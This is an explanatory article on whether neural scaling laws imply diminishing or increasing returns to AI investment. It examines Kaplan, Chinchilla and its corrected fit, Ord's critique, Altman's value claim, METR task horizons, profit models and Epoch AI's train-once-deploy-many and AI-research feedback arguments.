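# Neural scaling laws and increasing returns to scale in arguments about AI

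## What "returns to scale" means in economics and in the scaling laws

Neural scaling laws are formulas that relate an AI model's error to the resources used to train it. The best-known ones concern language models, the systems behind chatbots, which learn by predicting the next piece of a text. The error falls slowly as developers add computing power, and each further reduction takes more computing power than the last, a clear example of what economists call diminishing returns.

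People also cite these laws when they argue that spending on AI brings increasing returns, so that a developer who doubles the budget gets more than twice as much back. They usually reason that better models cross thresholds of usefulness or help to build more AI. The laws and this argument can both be right because they tend to concern different outputs. The laws describe prediction error, while the argument is about money or research progress. Comparing them takes some care because economists define "returns" more strictly than machine-learning researchers usually do.

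### Returns in economics

A production function is a rule that gives the output a producer gets from each combination of inputs. Suppose a bakery's daily output is

loaves = 100 × ovens^0.6 × bakers^0.6

One baker with one oven makes 100 loaves. A second baker at the same oven brings the total to about 152, and a third brings it to about 193, so the second adds 52 loaves and the third only 41. Economists call this diminishing marginal returns, which means that each further unit of one input adds less output than the last while the other inputs stay fixed. Doubling both inputs has a different effect, since two bakers with two ovens make about 230 loaves, more than twice the original 100. This is increasing returns to scale, which means that multiplying all inputs by the same factor increases output by more than that factor. Returns to scale are constant if output grows by exactly that factor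 and decreasing if it grows by less. The bakery therefore has both diminishing marginal returns and increasing returns to scale.

We can compare both ideas using elasticity, the percentage change in an output for a one percent change in an input. In a formula like the bakery's, each input's elasticity is its exponent, so one percent more bakers means 0.6 percent more bread. One percent more of every input means 1.2 percent more bread, because the elasticities add. A sum above 1 means increasing returns to scale.

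Machine-learning usage is looser. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, calls the exponent in a formula where only model size, data or compute varies a "return-to-scale exponent". An economist would call that exponent an elasticity, and it measures returns to scale only when the one varying quantity represents all the inputs together.

### The 2020 scaling laws

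The work that made scaling laws famous came mostly from OpenAI. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) trained transformers, the type of neural network behind nearly all current language models. The models ranged in size from 768 parameters (the adjustable numbers that a network learns) to 1.5 billion, and were trained on between 22 million and 23 billion tokens (words or fragments of words) of web text. The researchers then measured each model's loss, or average error in predicting the next token. The loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that came next, averaged over many tokens. A loss of 2 means that the model typically gave the right token a probability of about 14%.

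Loss followed a power law in each resource, meaning that it varied as a fixed power of that resource and made a straight line on a plot with two logarithmic axes. The exponents were 0.076 for parameters, 0.095 for data and 0.050 for training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to make the model. Because these exponents are small, doubling the parameters cuts the loss by only about 5%. Halving the loss through compute takes 2^(1/0.050) = 2^20, or about a million, times as much compute, even when the developer divides it between model size and training in the best way.

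Kaplan and colleagues use the phrase "diminishing returns" for two different things. Early in the paper, it describes what happens when parameters grow while data stay fixed, or the reverse. A developer can avoid this by increasing both; by the paper's estimate, a model eight times larger needs about five times the data. In the closing discussion, they write that, because the relations are power laws, "there are diminishing returns with increasing scale". Here the phrase also covers compute, where model and data grow together in the best proportion and neither is a bottleneck. Economists call this decreasing returns to scale. It is a much stronger claim, and it is the relevant one for a company that can afford to expand everything at once.

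### A formula with a floor

Taken literally, the 2020 formulas let loss fall all the way to zero. It cannot, since nobody can predict text perfectly, and Kaplan and colleagues knew that their lines would have to level off somewhere. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, built the floor into the formula. They trained more than 400 models, from 70 million to 16 billion parameters, and described the results by

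L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the loss of an ideal predictor. The second term is the penalty for a finite model and the third is the penalty for finite training data. Their practical conclusion was that parameters and tokens should grow in equal proportion, whereas Kaplan and colleagues had put most of any extra compute into parameters. To check it they trained Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. It used the same compute as Gopher, an earlier model four times its size, and beat it on nearly every test, for example by 67.6% to 60.0% on a large set of exam questions.

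The constants they published were wrong, however. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 data points from the positions and colours of the dots in one of the original figures and fitted the formula again. The original fitting program had stopped too early, and rounding one exponent from 0.2849 to 0.28 had made things worse. Their corrected version is

L = 1.8172 + 482.01/N^0.3478 + 2085.43/D^0.3658

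with standard errors of 0.02 on each exponent and 0.03 on the floor. The part of the loss above 1.8172 is the reducible loss. One divided by the reducible loss serves here as a measure of quality, so that a higher number means a better model. Starting from Chinchilla, the formula gives these values:

| Parameters | Tokens | Compute | Total loss | Reducible loss | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
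| 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 1× | 1.974 | 0.157 | 6.4 |
| 700 billion | 1.4 trillion | 10× | 1.929 | 0.112 | 8.9 |
| unlimited | 1.4 trillion | unlimited | 1.892 | 0.075 | 13.3 |
| 700 billion | 14 trillion | 100× | 1.886 | 0.069 | 14.5 |

Increasing both inputs tenfold cuts total loss by about 4% and reducible loss, the part above an ideal predictor's loss, by about 56%. Both percentages describe the same improvement. The typical probability assigned to the right token rises from 13.9% to 15.2%, and an ideal predictor would reach 16.2%.

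The table also separates the two meanings of diminishing returns. An infinitely large model trained on Chinchilla's data would still be slightly worse than a model with ten times Chinchilla's parameters and data, so holding data fixed severely limits the gains from model size. Even when both inputs increase tenfold, quality rises only 2.3-fold. That is an elasticity of about 0.35, whereas constant returns to scale would require an elasticity of 1.

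The elasticity with respect to compute is only half of that. Doubling a bakery's ovens and bakers doubles its costs, but doubling a model's parameters (N) and training tokens (D) quadruples the compute. Training compute is roughly 6 × N × D, because every parameter takes part in processing every token. A tenfold increase in both inputs therefore requires a hundredfold increase in compute, and the same 2.3-fold gain in quality gives an elasticity of about 0.18, which is the relevant figure for arguments about spending.

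It also follows from the formula, as *Continued AI Scaling Requires Repeated Efficiency Doublings* (Lu, 2026) shows. With compute fixed, loss is lowest when a small shift from tokens to parameters no longer helps, which happens when αA/N^α equals βB/D^β. N therefore grows as C^(β/(α+β)) and D as C^(α/(α+β)), and both penalty terms shrink as C^(−αβ/(α+β)). With the corrected exponents, αβ/(α+β) is 0.178, so halving the reducible loss takes 2^(1/0.178), or about 49, times the compute.

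The figure of 49 is approximate. The faulty original constants give 88, and moving both corrected exponents up or down by one standard error gives 40 or 62. Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov (2026), in *On the origin of neural scaling laws*, fitted the same data with a small neural network instead of the formula and got a compute exponent of 0.16, which gives 76. All of these figures are far below a million.

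### Predictable but poor

In *The Scaling Paradox* (2025), an essay for the research organisation Forethought, the philosopher Toby Ord defines accuracy as one divided by the total loss. Under the 2020 exponents, the compute a developer needs then grows as the 20th power of accuracy. He notes that computer scientists rarely call a problem tractable when the resources it needs grow that fast. He also notes that GPT-3 and GPT-4 each used about 70 times the compute of the model before, and that in any other part of life 70 times the resources should bring a visible improvement. He accepts that the laws are smooth and long-lasting, but describes them as evidence of "poor but predictable scaling". He does not conclude that the investment is foolish, and allows that financial returns might rise faster than linearly with resources even though the technical measures do not.

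Ord goes on to claim that the Chinchilla results make matters worse, if anything, because their curve of loss against compute bends away from a straight line on logarithmic axes. The bend is real, and Hoffmann and colleagues report it themselves. But any curve with a floor has to bend in this way. At Chinchilla's size the reducible part is only 8% of the total loss, so a one percent cut in the reducible part takes less than a tenth of a percent off the total. The elasticity of total loss to compute is then about 0.014 in size, well below the 0.050 of 2020, and it goes on shrinking towards zero. No amount of compute will halve Chinchilla's total loss. Meanwhile the reducible loss keeps falling at a steady exponent of 0.18, more than three times the 2020 figure. (The floor may not account for everything. Hoffmann and colleagues also saw the best model size grow more slowly than a power law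 at high compute, which their formula does not produce.)

So Ord is right about total loss, but a thought experiment in the 2020 paper suggests that total loss is the wrong thing to measure. If someone appended random tokens to every text, every model's loss would rise by the same constant. No model would have become worse at anything, but accuracy as Ord defines it would scale worse than before. Kaplan and colleagues concluded that in such a case the distance from the floor would be "a more meaningful performance metric", and that even a small decrease in it could be a significant gain in practice. Ordinary text also contains plenty of unpredictability, so the same reasoning applies to it. Leaving the floor out of a fit can also understate the exponent by more than a factor of two, as Barkeshli and colleagues show, so the 2020 exponents may be small partly for that reason.

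Estimates of reducible loss are uncertain because nobody observes the floor, which has to be extrapolated. Chinchilla was 0.23 above the floor in the original fit and is 0.16 above it in the corrected fit, which is a large revision.

The physicists Succi, Coveney and Hansen think the floor changes nothing important. Their 2026 paper, *On the Smallness of the Large Language Models Scaling Exponents*, calls exponents between 0.05 and 0.10 unsustainable, since at 0.10 halving the loss takes 1,024 times the resources. They accept that there is a floor, and argue that it lowers the effective exponent from about 1/3 to this range as datasets grow. That is correct for total loss, which they use to define the effective exponent, but it doesn't answer the random-token argument. Their concern about resources is harder to dismiss, since halving the reducible loss once takes 49 times the compute and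 halving it twice takes about 2,400 times. It is fair to call these returns "poor" on either measure, but calling them "worse" depends on counting the part of the loss that no model can remove.

### Whether the exponents stay constant

All of this assumes that the exponents are constant. Liu and Gore (2026), in *Neural Scaling Universality*, argue that they are, and that the same values apply across a wide range of architectures and data. These values are 1/3 in parameters, 1/3 in data and therefore 1/6 in compute, so halving the error takes 64 times the compute. In their theory, the data exponent comes from softmax, the function that turns a network's outputs into probabilities. As predictions become sharply peaked, the learning signal fades as a power law. The parameter exponent comes from the network's width and depth. Error falls in inverse proportion to each, and the number of parameters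 grows as width squared times depth, so when width and depth grow in proportion, each grows as the cube root of the number of parameters. Three families of models fit these values well. Liu and Gore still present the idea as a hypothesis, and good fits over a limited range of sizes cannot rule out exponents that are only close to theirs.

The older view is that the exponents come from the data. *Deriving Neural Scaling Laws from the statistics of natural language* (Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues, 2026) calculates the data exponent from how quickly extra context reduces uncertainty about the next token in a text and how quickly the correlation between tokens fades with distance. On this view, a different kind of text could have a different exponent. Liu and Gore put the calculated value at 0.14 to 0.19 and suggest that it describes early training, before the steeper law applies.

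Results from Barkeshli and colleagues pose problems for both camps. They trained small transformers on random walks through a network of points, data that contain no power laws, and the loss still followed a power law. But when they moved from simple word-pair statistics to real text, the parameter exponent fell from about 1.0 to about 0.5, which is hard to reconcile with a single universal value. They also found that the data exponent in the Chinchilla data ranged from roughly 0.3 to 0.6 depending on model size.

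This bears on another of Ord's claims, that better algorithms reduce the compute needed for a given quality by a constant factor and leave the exponent unchanged. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) supports this claim. Some of its statistical models allowed the exponents to improve over the years, and the estimated improvement was negligible. There are small exceptions. According to *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), switching from the 2020 proportions of parameters and data to Chinchilla's saves more compute at larger scales, assuming that developers had actually followed the 2020 recipe. *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (Ferbach, Paquette and colleagues, 2026) tested several optimizers, the procedures that adjust parameters during training. Its new optimizer's advantage over a standard one reached about 40% and grew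 with model size, up to 2.6 billion parameters, while the advantage of some rival optimizers shrank. Ord's claim therefore looks like a good approximation, and none of the measured departures would bring a compute elasticity of 0.18 close to 1.

### Falling below the curve

Commentators also say that scaling has hit "diminishing returns" when a new model disappoints, and this use of the term causes most of the confusion in public debate. In *Scaling ‘Diminishing Returns’*, the essayist Gwern Branwen explains that such a claim is news only if it means that results are worse than the known power laws predict. A model that performs exactly as predicted shows no diminishing returns in this sense, although the power laws themselves describe steeply diminishing returns.

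Gwern writes in *The Scaling Hypothesis*, his essay on GPT-3, that the huge increase in size "did not run into diminishing or negative returns". Kaplan and colleagues had written in the same year that returns diminish with scale. Both statements are true, because Gwern was comparing GPT-3 with what sceptics expected and Kaplan and colleagues were describing the slope of the curve. A model that stays on the curve is evidence that the law has not broken down, but it is no reason to think that returns are increasing.

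### Loss is not a quantity of goods

Bread can be counted in loaves. Two hundred loaves are twice as much bread as one hundred, and at a given price they bring in twice the money. Loss has no such unit, and neither does quality defined as one divided by reducible loss. Raising a model's quality from 6.4 to 14.5 does not give a customer 2.3 times as much of anything they buy.

The elasticity therefore depends on the choice of measure. Ord's accuracy has an elasticity to compute of about 0.014 at Chinchilla's size, while one divided by the reducible loss has an elasticity of 0.18. Squaring the second measure doubles its elasticity to 0.36, and raising it to the sixth power brings the elasticity above 1, which would count as increasing returns. Yet the models are the same, and all these measures rank them in the same order.

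It is also not obvious which measure tracks usefulness. Kaplan and colleagues warned that smooth progress in loss may hide abrupt changes in ability. A contributor to *A quick note on AI scaling asymptotes*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, cites evidence that models retrained to classify things keep improving even as their original loss approaches the floor. Getting from a scaling law to an economic return requires a second relation, from loss to something that people pay for. Sam Altman proposes a relation of this kind when he claims that value grows faster than intelligence, while Epoch AI counts a different output in its argument from running many copies of one model. The exponent of 0.18 is compatible with increasing, constant or decreasing returns in money, depending on that second relation.

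## Sam Altman's claim that value grows faster than intelligence

In his February 2025 blog post *Three Observations*, Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, argues that the value of AI grows faster than its intelligence. He writes that a model's intelligence is roughly the logarithm of the resources that go into it, chiefly training compute, data and inference compute (the computing power used to run the finished model). He adds that the cost of using a given level of AI falls about tenfold every 12 months. His third observation is that the "socioeconomic value of linearly increasing intelligence is super-exponential in nature". He concludes from this that there is "no reason for exponentially increasing investment to stop in the near future".

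Intelligence that grows with the logarithm of resources has diminishing returns. It rises by the same amount each time resources double, so each step takes twice as many additional resources as the one before. Altman argues that value rises steeply enough with intelligence to outweigh this, but he does not give the numbers that would determine whether it does.

### The algebra

Let C stand for all the resources together, measured as a multiple of the level at which intelligence counts as zero. Altman's first observation is then I = k ln C, where ln is the natural logarithm and k is a constant. Different assumptions about value (V) give different returns:

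| Value in terms of intelligence | Value in terms of resources | Elasticity of value to resources |
|---|---|---|
| V = bI | bk ln C | 1/ln C |
| V = exp(bI) | C^(bk) | bk |
| V = exp(I²) | exp(k²(ln C)²) | 2k² ln C |

If value is exponential in intelligence, the exponential cancels the logarithm, and value is proportional to a power of C. Returns increase only if the exponent, bk, is greater than 1. For example, if ten times the resources always triple the value, value is exponential in intelligence, but the exponent is only about 0.48, so returns diminish.

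Altman writes "super-exponential", which is a stronger claim than exponential growth. In the last row of the table, the elasticity keeps rising and must eventually pass 1, but that may take a very long time. It happens when C reaches about 270,000 if k is 0.2, and about 5 × 10^21 if k is 0.1. Nobody knows what level of resources corresponds to zero intelligence, so the formula can't be used to tell whether developers have reached that threshold.

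The scaling laws contribute only the logarithm to this result, and the logarithm depends on how intelligence is measured. In the corrected Chinchilla formula, quality (one divided by the reducible loss) grows as compute to the power 0.178. Altman's first observation fits this formula if "intelligence" means the logarithm of quality, with k equal to 0.178. Value that is exponential in intelligence is then a power of quality, which describes the same facts but sounds much less dramatic.

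Returns to compute increase only if value rises faster than about the 5.6th power of quality, because 1/0.178 is about 5.6. Doubling quality takes about 49 times the compute, so for returns to increase, it has to make the model more than about 49 times as valuable.

Investment can still make sense below that point. Suppose that value is merely proportional to quality, and that a developer is spending $10 billion on a model worth $100 billion. Another 1% of spending costs $100 million and adds about $180 million of value. Once the budget passes about $20 billion, however, further spending adds less value than it costs. Spending can keep growing exponentially only if returns increase or something else, such as cheaper hardware, keeps raising that limit.

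### Thresholds and sudden abilities

People usually expect value to rise so steeply because models cross capability thresholds, levels of quality below which a model is useless for a given task or customer. Kaplan and colleagues warned that smooth loss curves may hide abrupt changes, using the phrase "more is different". They compared loss to the growth of the whole economy, which is smooth and does not reveal the particular technologies behind it.

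That comparison also counts against Altman's claim. New technologies may arrive abruptly, but total output grows smoothly because it is the sum of many separate changes. If the value of AI is a sum over many tasks, each with its own threshold, it will rise smoothly too. With a single threshold, a developer gets a huge return for crossing it but no additional return for going further. For returns to keep increasing, each improvement in quality has to add much more value than the last.

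Researchers have argued for years about whether models really gain abilities suddenly. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) listed tasks, such as multi-digit arithmetic, on which models scored near chance up to a certain size and then improved sharply. *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) replied that most of these jumps came from how answers were scored. If a ten-token answer counts only when every token is right, a model with 50% accuracy per token succeeds about once in a thousand attempts. At 80% accuracy it succeeds 11% of the time, and at 95%, 60% of the time. Scores that gave credit for partly correct answers usually rose smoothly as models grew.

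Later work found that the scoring method does not explain every sudden improvement. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) reported tasks on which models did no better than chance until their training loss fell below a particular level, even under smooth scoring.

The choice of score matters less for the economic question than this debate suggests. A customer who needs the whole answer to be right will pay according to the all-or-nothing score, even if the model's underlying accuracy improves smoothly.

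### Long tasks

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) applies the same multiplication to tasks with many steps. If a model gets each step right with probability p, and any mistake ruins the task, its chance of completing H steps is p^H, which falls to 50% at H = ln 0.5/ln p. That is about 69 steps at 99% accuracy per step and about 693 at 99.9%, so a gain of 0.9 percentage points lets the model complete tasks ten times longer with the same odds. Since employers often pay people for their time, Sinha and colleagues suggest that task length may be a better guide to economic value than accuracy on short tests.

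Their experiment removed the need for knowledge and planning. They gave each model a dictionary that matched five-letter words to numbers between −99 and 99. On every turn the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The models had between 4 and 32 billion parameters, and all but the two smallest almost always got the first step right. Yet even the best model's accuracy fell below 50% within 15 turns. Larger models stayed accurate for more turns, and the gains did not seem to shrink as size increased. However, the researchers had at most four sizes from any one family and chose not to fit a scaling law.

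Models also made more mistakes after the researchers put wrong totals into the record of earlier turns, and larger models were no better protected. Letting models reason in writing before they answered removed this effect in the model family they tested and greatly increased how many steps a model could complete in a single turn. Without reasoning, DeepSeek-V3 managed at most six steps, while its reasoning version, R1, managed over 100. Among the leading models of 2025, GPT-5 reached 2,176 steps at 80% accuracy and Claude-4 Sonnet reached 432. Much of the improvement therefore came from inference compute and a different kind of training, so crediting it all to larger models would overstate the return to size.

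The compounding is real, but it does not turn diminishing returns into increasing ones. When p is close to 1, the formula is approximately H = 0.69/(1 − p), so task length is inversely proportional to the error per step. Raising p from 99% to 99.9% cuts errors to a tenth and increases task length from 69 steps to 693. If the error per step fell only in proportion to reducible loss, that increase would take about 400,000 times the compute, and each doubling of task length would take 49 times the compute. For task length to show increasing returns to compute, step errors would have to fall far faster than reducible loss does.

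### Task length and compute in practice

The best-known measurements of task length come from METR, a research organisation that tests AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks using software tools. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains METR's measure, the 50% time horizon. This is the length of task, in human experts' working time, at which an agent is expected to succeed half the time. In January 2026, METR (2026) estimated that the time horizon doubles every 196 days over the long run, or grows about 3.6-fold a year. Training compute for frontier language models grows faster, at fivefold a year, and doubles every 5.2 months, according to *Trends in AI* (2026), a dashboard from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the industry.

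Dividing the logarithm of 3.6 by the logarithm of 5 gives an apparent elasticity of 0.80. This is much higher than 0.18, but still below 1. If value were proportional to task length, returns to training compute would be decreasing. They would increase if value rose faster than the 1.25th power of task length, which is not absurd. METR counts only tasks that people cannot easily split into independent parts, so a month of coherent work may well be worth more than twenty separate days of it. (By that standard, adding up 2,176 numbers is not a long task at all.)

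A trend over time is a poor measure of the return to compute, however, because algorithms also improve over the same years. If better algorithms make compute three times as productive each year, effective compute (compute multiplied by the gains from algorithms) grows 15-fold a year, and the elasticity drops to 0.48. Agents have also had more inference compute to work with, and neither elasticity is adjusted for that.

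*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) gives a reason for not subtracting the contribution of algorithms. In their model, spending on compute also produces algorithmic progress, so the growth rate of task length is proportional to the growth rate of compute. The figure of 0.80 would then include both the direct effect of compute and its effect through algorithms. Progress would also slow when compute growth slows. Under OpenAI's projection of its compute, the model predicts that AI will reach 80% reliability on month-long tasks seven years later than the simple trend predicts.

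The rate of growth is better established than the task lengths. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), the LessWrong contributor ErnestScribbler allowed for uncertainty in the human completion times and found that METR's doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, though individual horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. METR calls measurements above 16 hours unreliable on the tasks behind these estimates. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) warns that capabilities are getting harder to measure.

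Task length is also an uneven measure of difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that difficulty barely rises between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

Ordinary work is messier than METR's tasks. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares extrapolations of METR's trend with data from inside two AI companies. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated task lengths are 33 times what OpenAI measured on its own work and 41 times what Google measured. OpenAI's internal figure also grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than the extrapolation implied. If that gap persists, 0.80 is too high for the work that companies pay for.

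### A model with customers in it

Hao and Merrill (2026) turn the idea of thresholds into an economic model in *A Theory of Training Profit-Optimal LLMs*. A firm with no competitors decides how large a language model to train, how much data to use and how many tokens to sell. Each customer pays only for a language model that meets their minimum quality. The density of these minimums at quality q is proportional to 1/q^(1+γ). The highest price the firm can charge for a token is proportional to the number of customers whose minimum its language model meets.

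The parameter γ (gamma) therefore determines how quickly the top price rises with quality. When γ is 0, each doubling of quality brings in the same number of new customers, and the top price grows with the logarithm of quality. When γ is −1, each additional unit of quality brings in the same number of new customers, and the top price grows in direct proportion to quality. Hao and Merrill do not consider values below −1.

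Revenue rises faster than the top price because a better model also sells more tokens. If we ignore the cost of running the model, revenue is proportional to the square of the top price. So even at γ = −1, revenue grows only as the square of quality, and its elasticity to compute is about 0.36. For increasing returns, revenue would have to grow as the 5.6th power of quality, which means a γ of about −2.8. Thresholds would then have to become about 3.5 times denser with each doubling of quality.

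The most profitable training budget can still grow exponentially in this model, because hardware and algorithms keep improving. Using growth rates from Epoch AI, Hao and Merrill assume that each year a dollar buys 1.37 times as much compute and algorithms become three times as efficient. They calculate that profit-optimal training compute can grow by a factor of at most 4.11 a year at γ = 0 and 7.59 at γ = −1. (With the exponent they state, their formula gives 8.6 for the second case.) Actual training compute grows fivefold a year, which they find matches the bound at a γ of about −0.77. They treat γ = 0 as a reasonable default, with significant uncertainty, and at that value developers are expanding training compute too fast to maximize profit.

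This comparison is flawed because the bounds apply to dollars, while the fivefold figure counts arithmetic operations. Since each dollar buys 1.37 times as much compute every year, spending has to grow only about 3.65-fold, which is below the bound for γ = 0. But the bounds are also loose. Maximising profit directly in the model, again ignoring running costs, gives a training budget that hardly grows at γ = 0 and grows about 5.5-fold a year at γ = −1. Its growth matches 3.65-fold at a γ of about −0.82. The two problems nearly cancel, so Hao and Merrill's main finding still holds. The current growth in spending is profitable for their firm only if the top price rises almost in proportion to quality.

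They write that Altman's claim about value "does not seem well-defined", though it might correspond to price and quality in their model. They agree that exponentially growing investment could be profitable, provided that hardware or algorithms also keep improving exponentially and data do not run short. This argument relies on falling costs, the subject of Altman's second observation, and does not require super-exponential value. If hardware stopped improving, their bound at γ = −1 would fall to 4.66, below the current fivefold growth. If data ran short, better hardware would reduce the best training budget, because the firm could train the same model on the same data for less.

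Hao and Merrill acknowledge that competition could change these results. Rivals might push prices down and leave more of the value with customers. This matters because Altman's claim is about value to society, while a developer has to cover its costs from revenue. Hao and Merrill also acknowledge that someone who expects AI to be exceptionally transformative might assume that the top price rises faster than quality, with γ below −1. Increasing returns to compute would still require γ to fall to about −2.8.

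Their model also leaves out self-improvement, in which better models speed up the research that makes the next ones cheaper or better. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) provides some evidence of this. As the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR estimates that capabilities are advancing about twice as fast (roughly 1.3 to 3 times) as they did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR thinks most of the acceleration is probably due to AI doing AI research. If task length grew even 1.3 times as fast as its long-run trend while training compute kept its pace, the apparent elasticity would rise from 0.80 to slightly above 1. Some of the efficiency gains that Hao and Merrill treat as coming from outside the firm would then be a return on the firm's earlier models. Outsiders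 can't easily judge the size of that return, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

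## Epoch AI's argument from training once and running many copies

Epoch AI argues that returns to scale increase because a developer can train a model once and then run as many copies as it has chips for. It measures returns by the amount of work AI can do, rather than by how much a better model is worth, as Altman does.

The argument adapts an older one about ideas, which the economist Paul Romer made central to growth theory in 1990. Ideas are non-rival, meaning that one person's use of an idea leaves no less of it for anyone else. A firm can therefore double its output by doubling only its people and capital, for example by building a second factory with a second workforce and the same designs. If it also improves the designs, output more than doubles, so returns to scale are increasing once ideas count as an input.

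A trained model is a file of numbers, so it is non-rival in the same way. Running a second copy takes more chips but no more training. A hospital that wants a second surgeon, by contrast, has to find another person who has spent years learning surgery. Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) conclude in *Train once, deploy many*, an essay for Epoch AI, that the case for increasing returns is much stronger for AI workers than for human ones.

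Copying alone gives increasing returns, but the effect shrinks as the compute budget grows. If a developer uses one unit of compute for training and one for running copies, doubling the budget to four units without retraining leaves three for running copies, so output triples. But a developer that already uses 100 units for running copies gets only 2.01 times the output from doubling its budget, because training was a tiny part of the original budget. For returns to keep increasing, extra training also has to make each copy more productive.

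### The production function

Let T be training compute, I inference compute and f(T, I) the resulting output, such as lines of code of a given quality. Epoch AI makes two assumptions. One is that twice as many copies of the same model do twice as much work, so that

f(T, I) = g(T) × I

where g(T) is the work done per unit of inference compute. The other is that developers can trade the two kinds of compute against each other. With ten times the training compute, they can cut inference compute by a factor of 10^c and still get the same output. In general, for any factor x,

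f(T, I) = f(T/x, I × x^c)

When x equals T, the right-hand side becomes f(1, I × T^c), which equals g(1) × I × T^c by the first assumption. Since g(1) is a constant, output is proportional to I × T^c.

The elasticity of output is 1 for inference compute and c for training compute, so it is 1 + c when both increase in proportion. Returns to scale are therefore increasing whenever c is positive. Doubling both inputs multiplies output by 2^(1+c), or by four when c is 1.

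Epoch AI's earlier research suggests that c is around 1, with substantial uncertainty. That research covered several ways to trade training compute against inference compute. Developers can train a small model for longer than usual (overtraining) or train it on the outputs of a larger one (distillation), and both use more training compute but save inference compute. They can also use more inference compute to save training compute, by having a model reason at length or attempt a problem many times and keep the best answer.

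### Why slowly falling loss does not rule this out

The parameter c compares training compute with inference compute at a fixed level of performance. Suppose a model's test score rises by five points with each tenfold increase in either training compute or inference compute per question. Either increase can then replace the other, so c is 1. If each increase added only half a point, c would still be 1, even though progress would be ten times slower.

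The loss exponents don't determine c either, because a single pair of exponents is consistent with any positive value of c, depending on how much a developer overtrains. In the corrected Chinchilla formula, a developer who starts with the best model size for a training budget can make the model slightly smaller at the same loss for almost no extra training compute. If the cost of running the model is proportional to its size, c therefore starts out very large. Making the model 2.2 times smaller takes 1.4 times the training compute, and c falls to 1. Making it 3.8 times smaller takes 3.8 times the training compute, and c falls to about 0.3. No amount of training can make it more than 6.8 times smaller without raising the loss.

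### Where the trade-off ends

Epoch AI acknowledges that these trades have a limited range, typically a few factors of ten even when developers combine several techniques. But it argues that developers don't have to move far from their usual balance of training and inference. They can train a little more, cut inference by the equivalent amount, add copies until the original balance returns, and then repeat. This works only if they can make the same trade with each larger model. Overtraining alone doesn't allow that, because it can cut inference compute by at most a factor of 6.8 at any given loss. Further gains have to come from other techniques, or from better models that need fewer steps to do the same work.

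Epoch AI also accepts that the process must eventually end, since every product needs a minimum amount of compute. Producing an original token takes at least about one operation. A model of Chinchilla's size uses roughly 140 billion operations per token, and when c is 1, each doubling of training compute halves that number. This allows at most about 37 doublings, and for most tasks extra training would stop helping much sooner.

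The argument also assumes fixed prices, so increasing returns in output may not mean increasing returns in revenue. If a developer doubles both kinds of compute and output quadruples, but the extra supply halves the price, revenue only doubles, which is a constant return to scale. If the price falls by more than half, returns to scale in revenue are decreasing.

### An economy that builds its own chips

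Growth can accelerate if AI also makes the chips it runs on. In Epoch AI's simplified economy, K is the stock of chips, a fraction q of them do training, and the rest make more chips:

dK/dt = (1 − q) × K × T^c

dT/dt = q × K

Epoch AI plots the case where c is 1, q is 1/2 and both stocks start at 1, which also has an exact solution. Dividing the first equation by the second gives dK/dT = T, so K = (T² + 1)/2. Substituting this into the second equation gives dT/dt = (T² + 1)/4, and therefore T = tan(t/4 + π/4). Both stocks become infinite at t = π. If c is 0, so that training adds nothing, the chip stock grows exponentially as e^(t/2).

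| Time | Chips when c = 1 | Chips when c = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1.9 | 1.6 |
| 2 | 6.3 | 2.7 |
| 3 | 399 | 4.5 |
| 3.1 | about 4,600 | 4.7 |

Any positive c leads to infinity in a finite time. At c = 0.1 it takes until about t = 22.

No real stock of chips becomes infinite, so some of the assumptions must eventually fail. Chips in this economy never wear out, and all output goes into making more of them, but moderate wear would only delay the explosion. The assumption that chip output is proportional to AI work matters more, because it leaves out factories, energy and raw materials. If those stay fixed and chip output grows only as AI work raised to the power s, growth explodes only when s × (1 + c) is greater than 1, so if c is 1, s must exceed one half. Growth also becomes exponential again once further training stops making the chips more productive.

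### Research on fixed hardware

AI could also speed up its own progress without new chips by finding better algorithms. In Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson express the strength of this feedback as r, the returns to research effort. This is the elasticity of software efficiency to cumulative research input, meaning the number of times efficiency doubles when that input doubles.

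Epoch AI illustrates the argument with an AI researcher that writes one paper a month. The first two papers double software efficiency, so the same chips can then run two researchers. If each doubling takes three times as many papers as the last (2, 6, 18), the doublings take 2, 3 and 4.5 months, and progress keeps slowing. If each takes only 1.5 times as many, the doublings take 2, 1.5 and 1.1 months, and the model reaches infinite efficiency after eight months. In the first case r is about 0.6, and in the second about 1.7. Research gets harder in both, but when r is above 1 the number of researchers grows faster than the difficulty.

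This assumes that AI does all the research. As long as humans do it, r can be above 1 without an explosion, because better software doesn't produce more human researchers.

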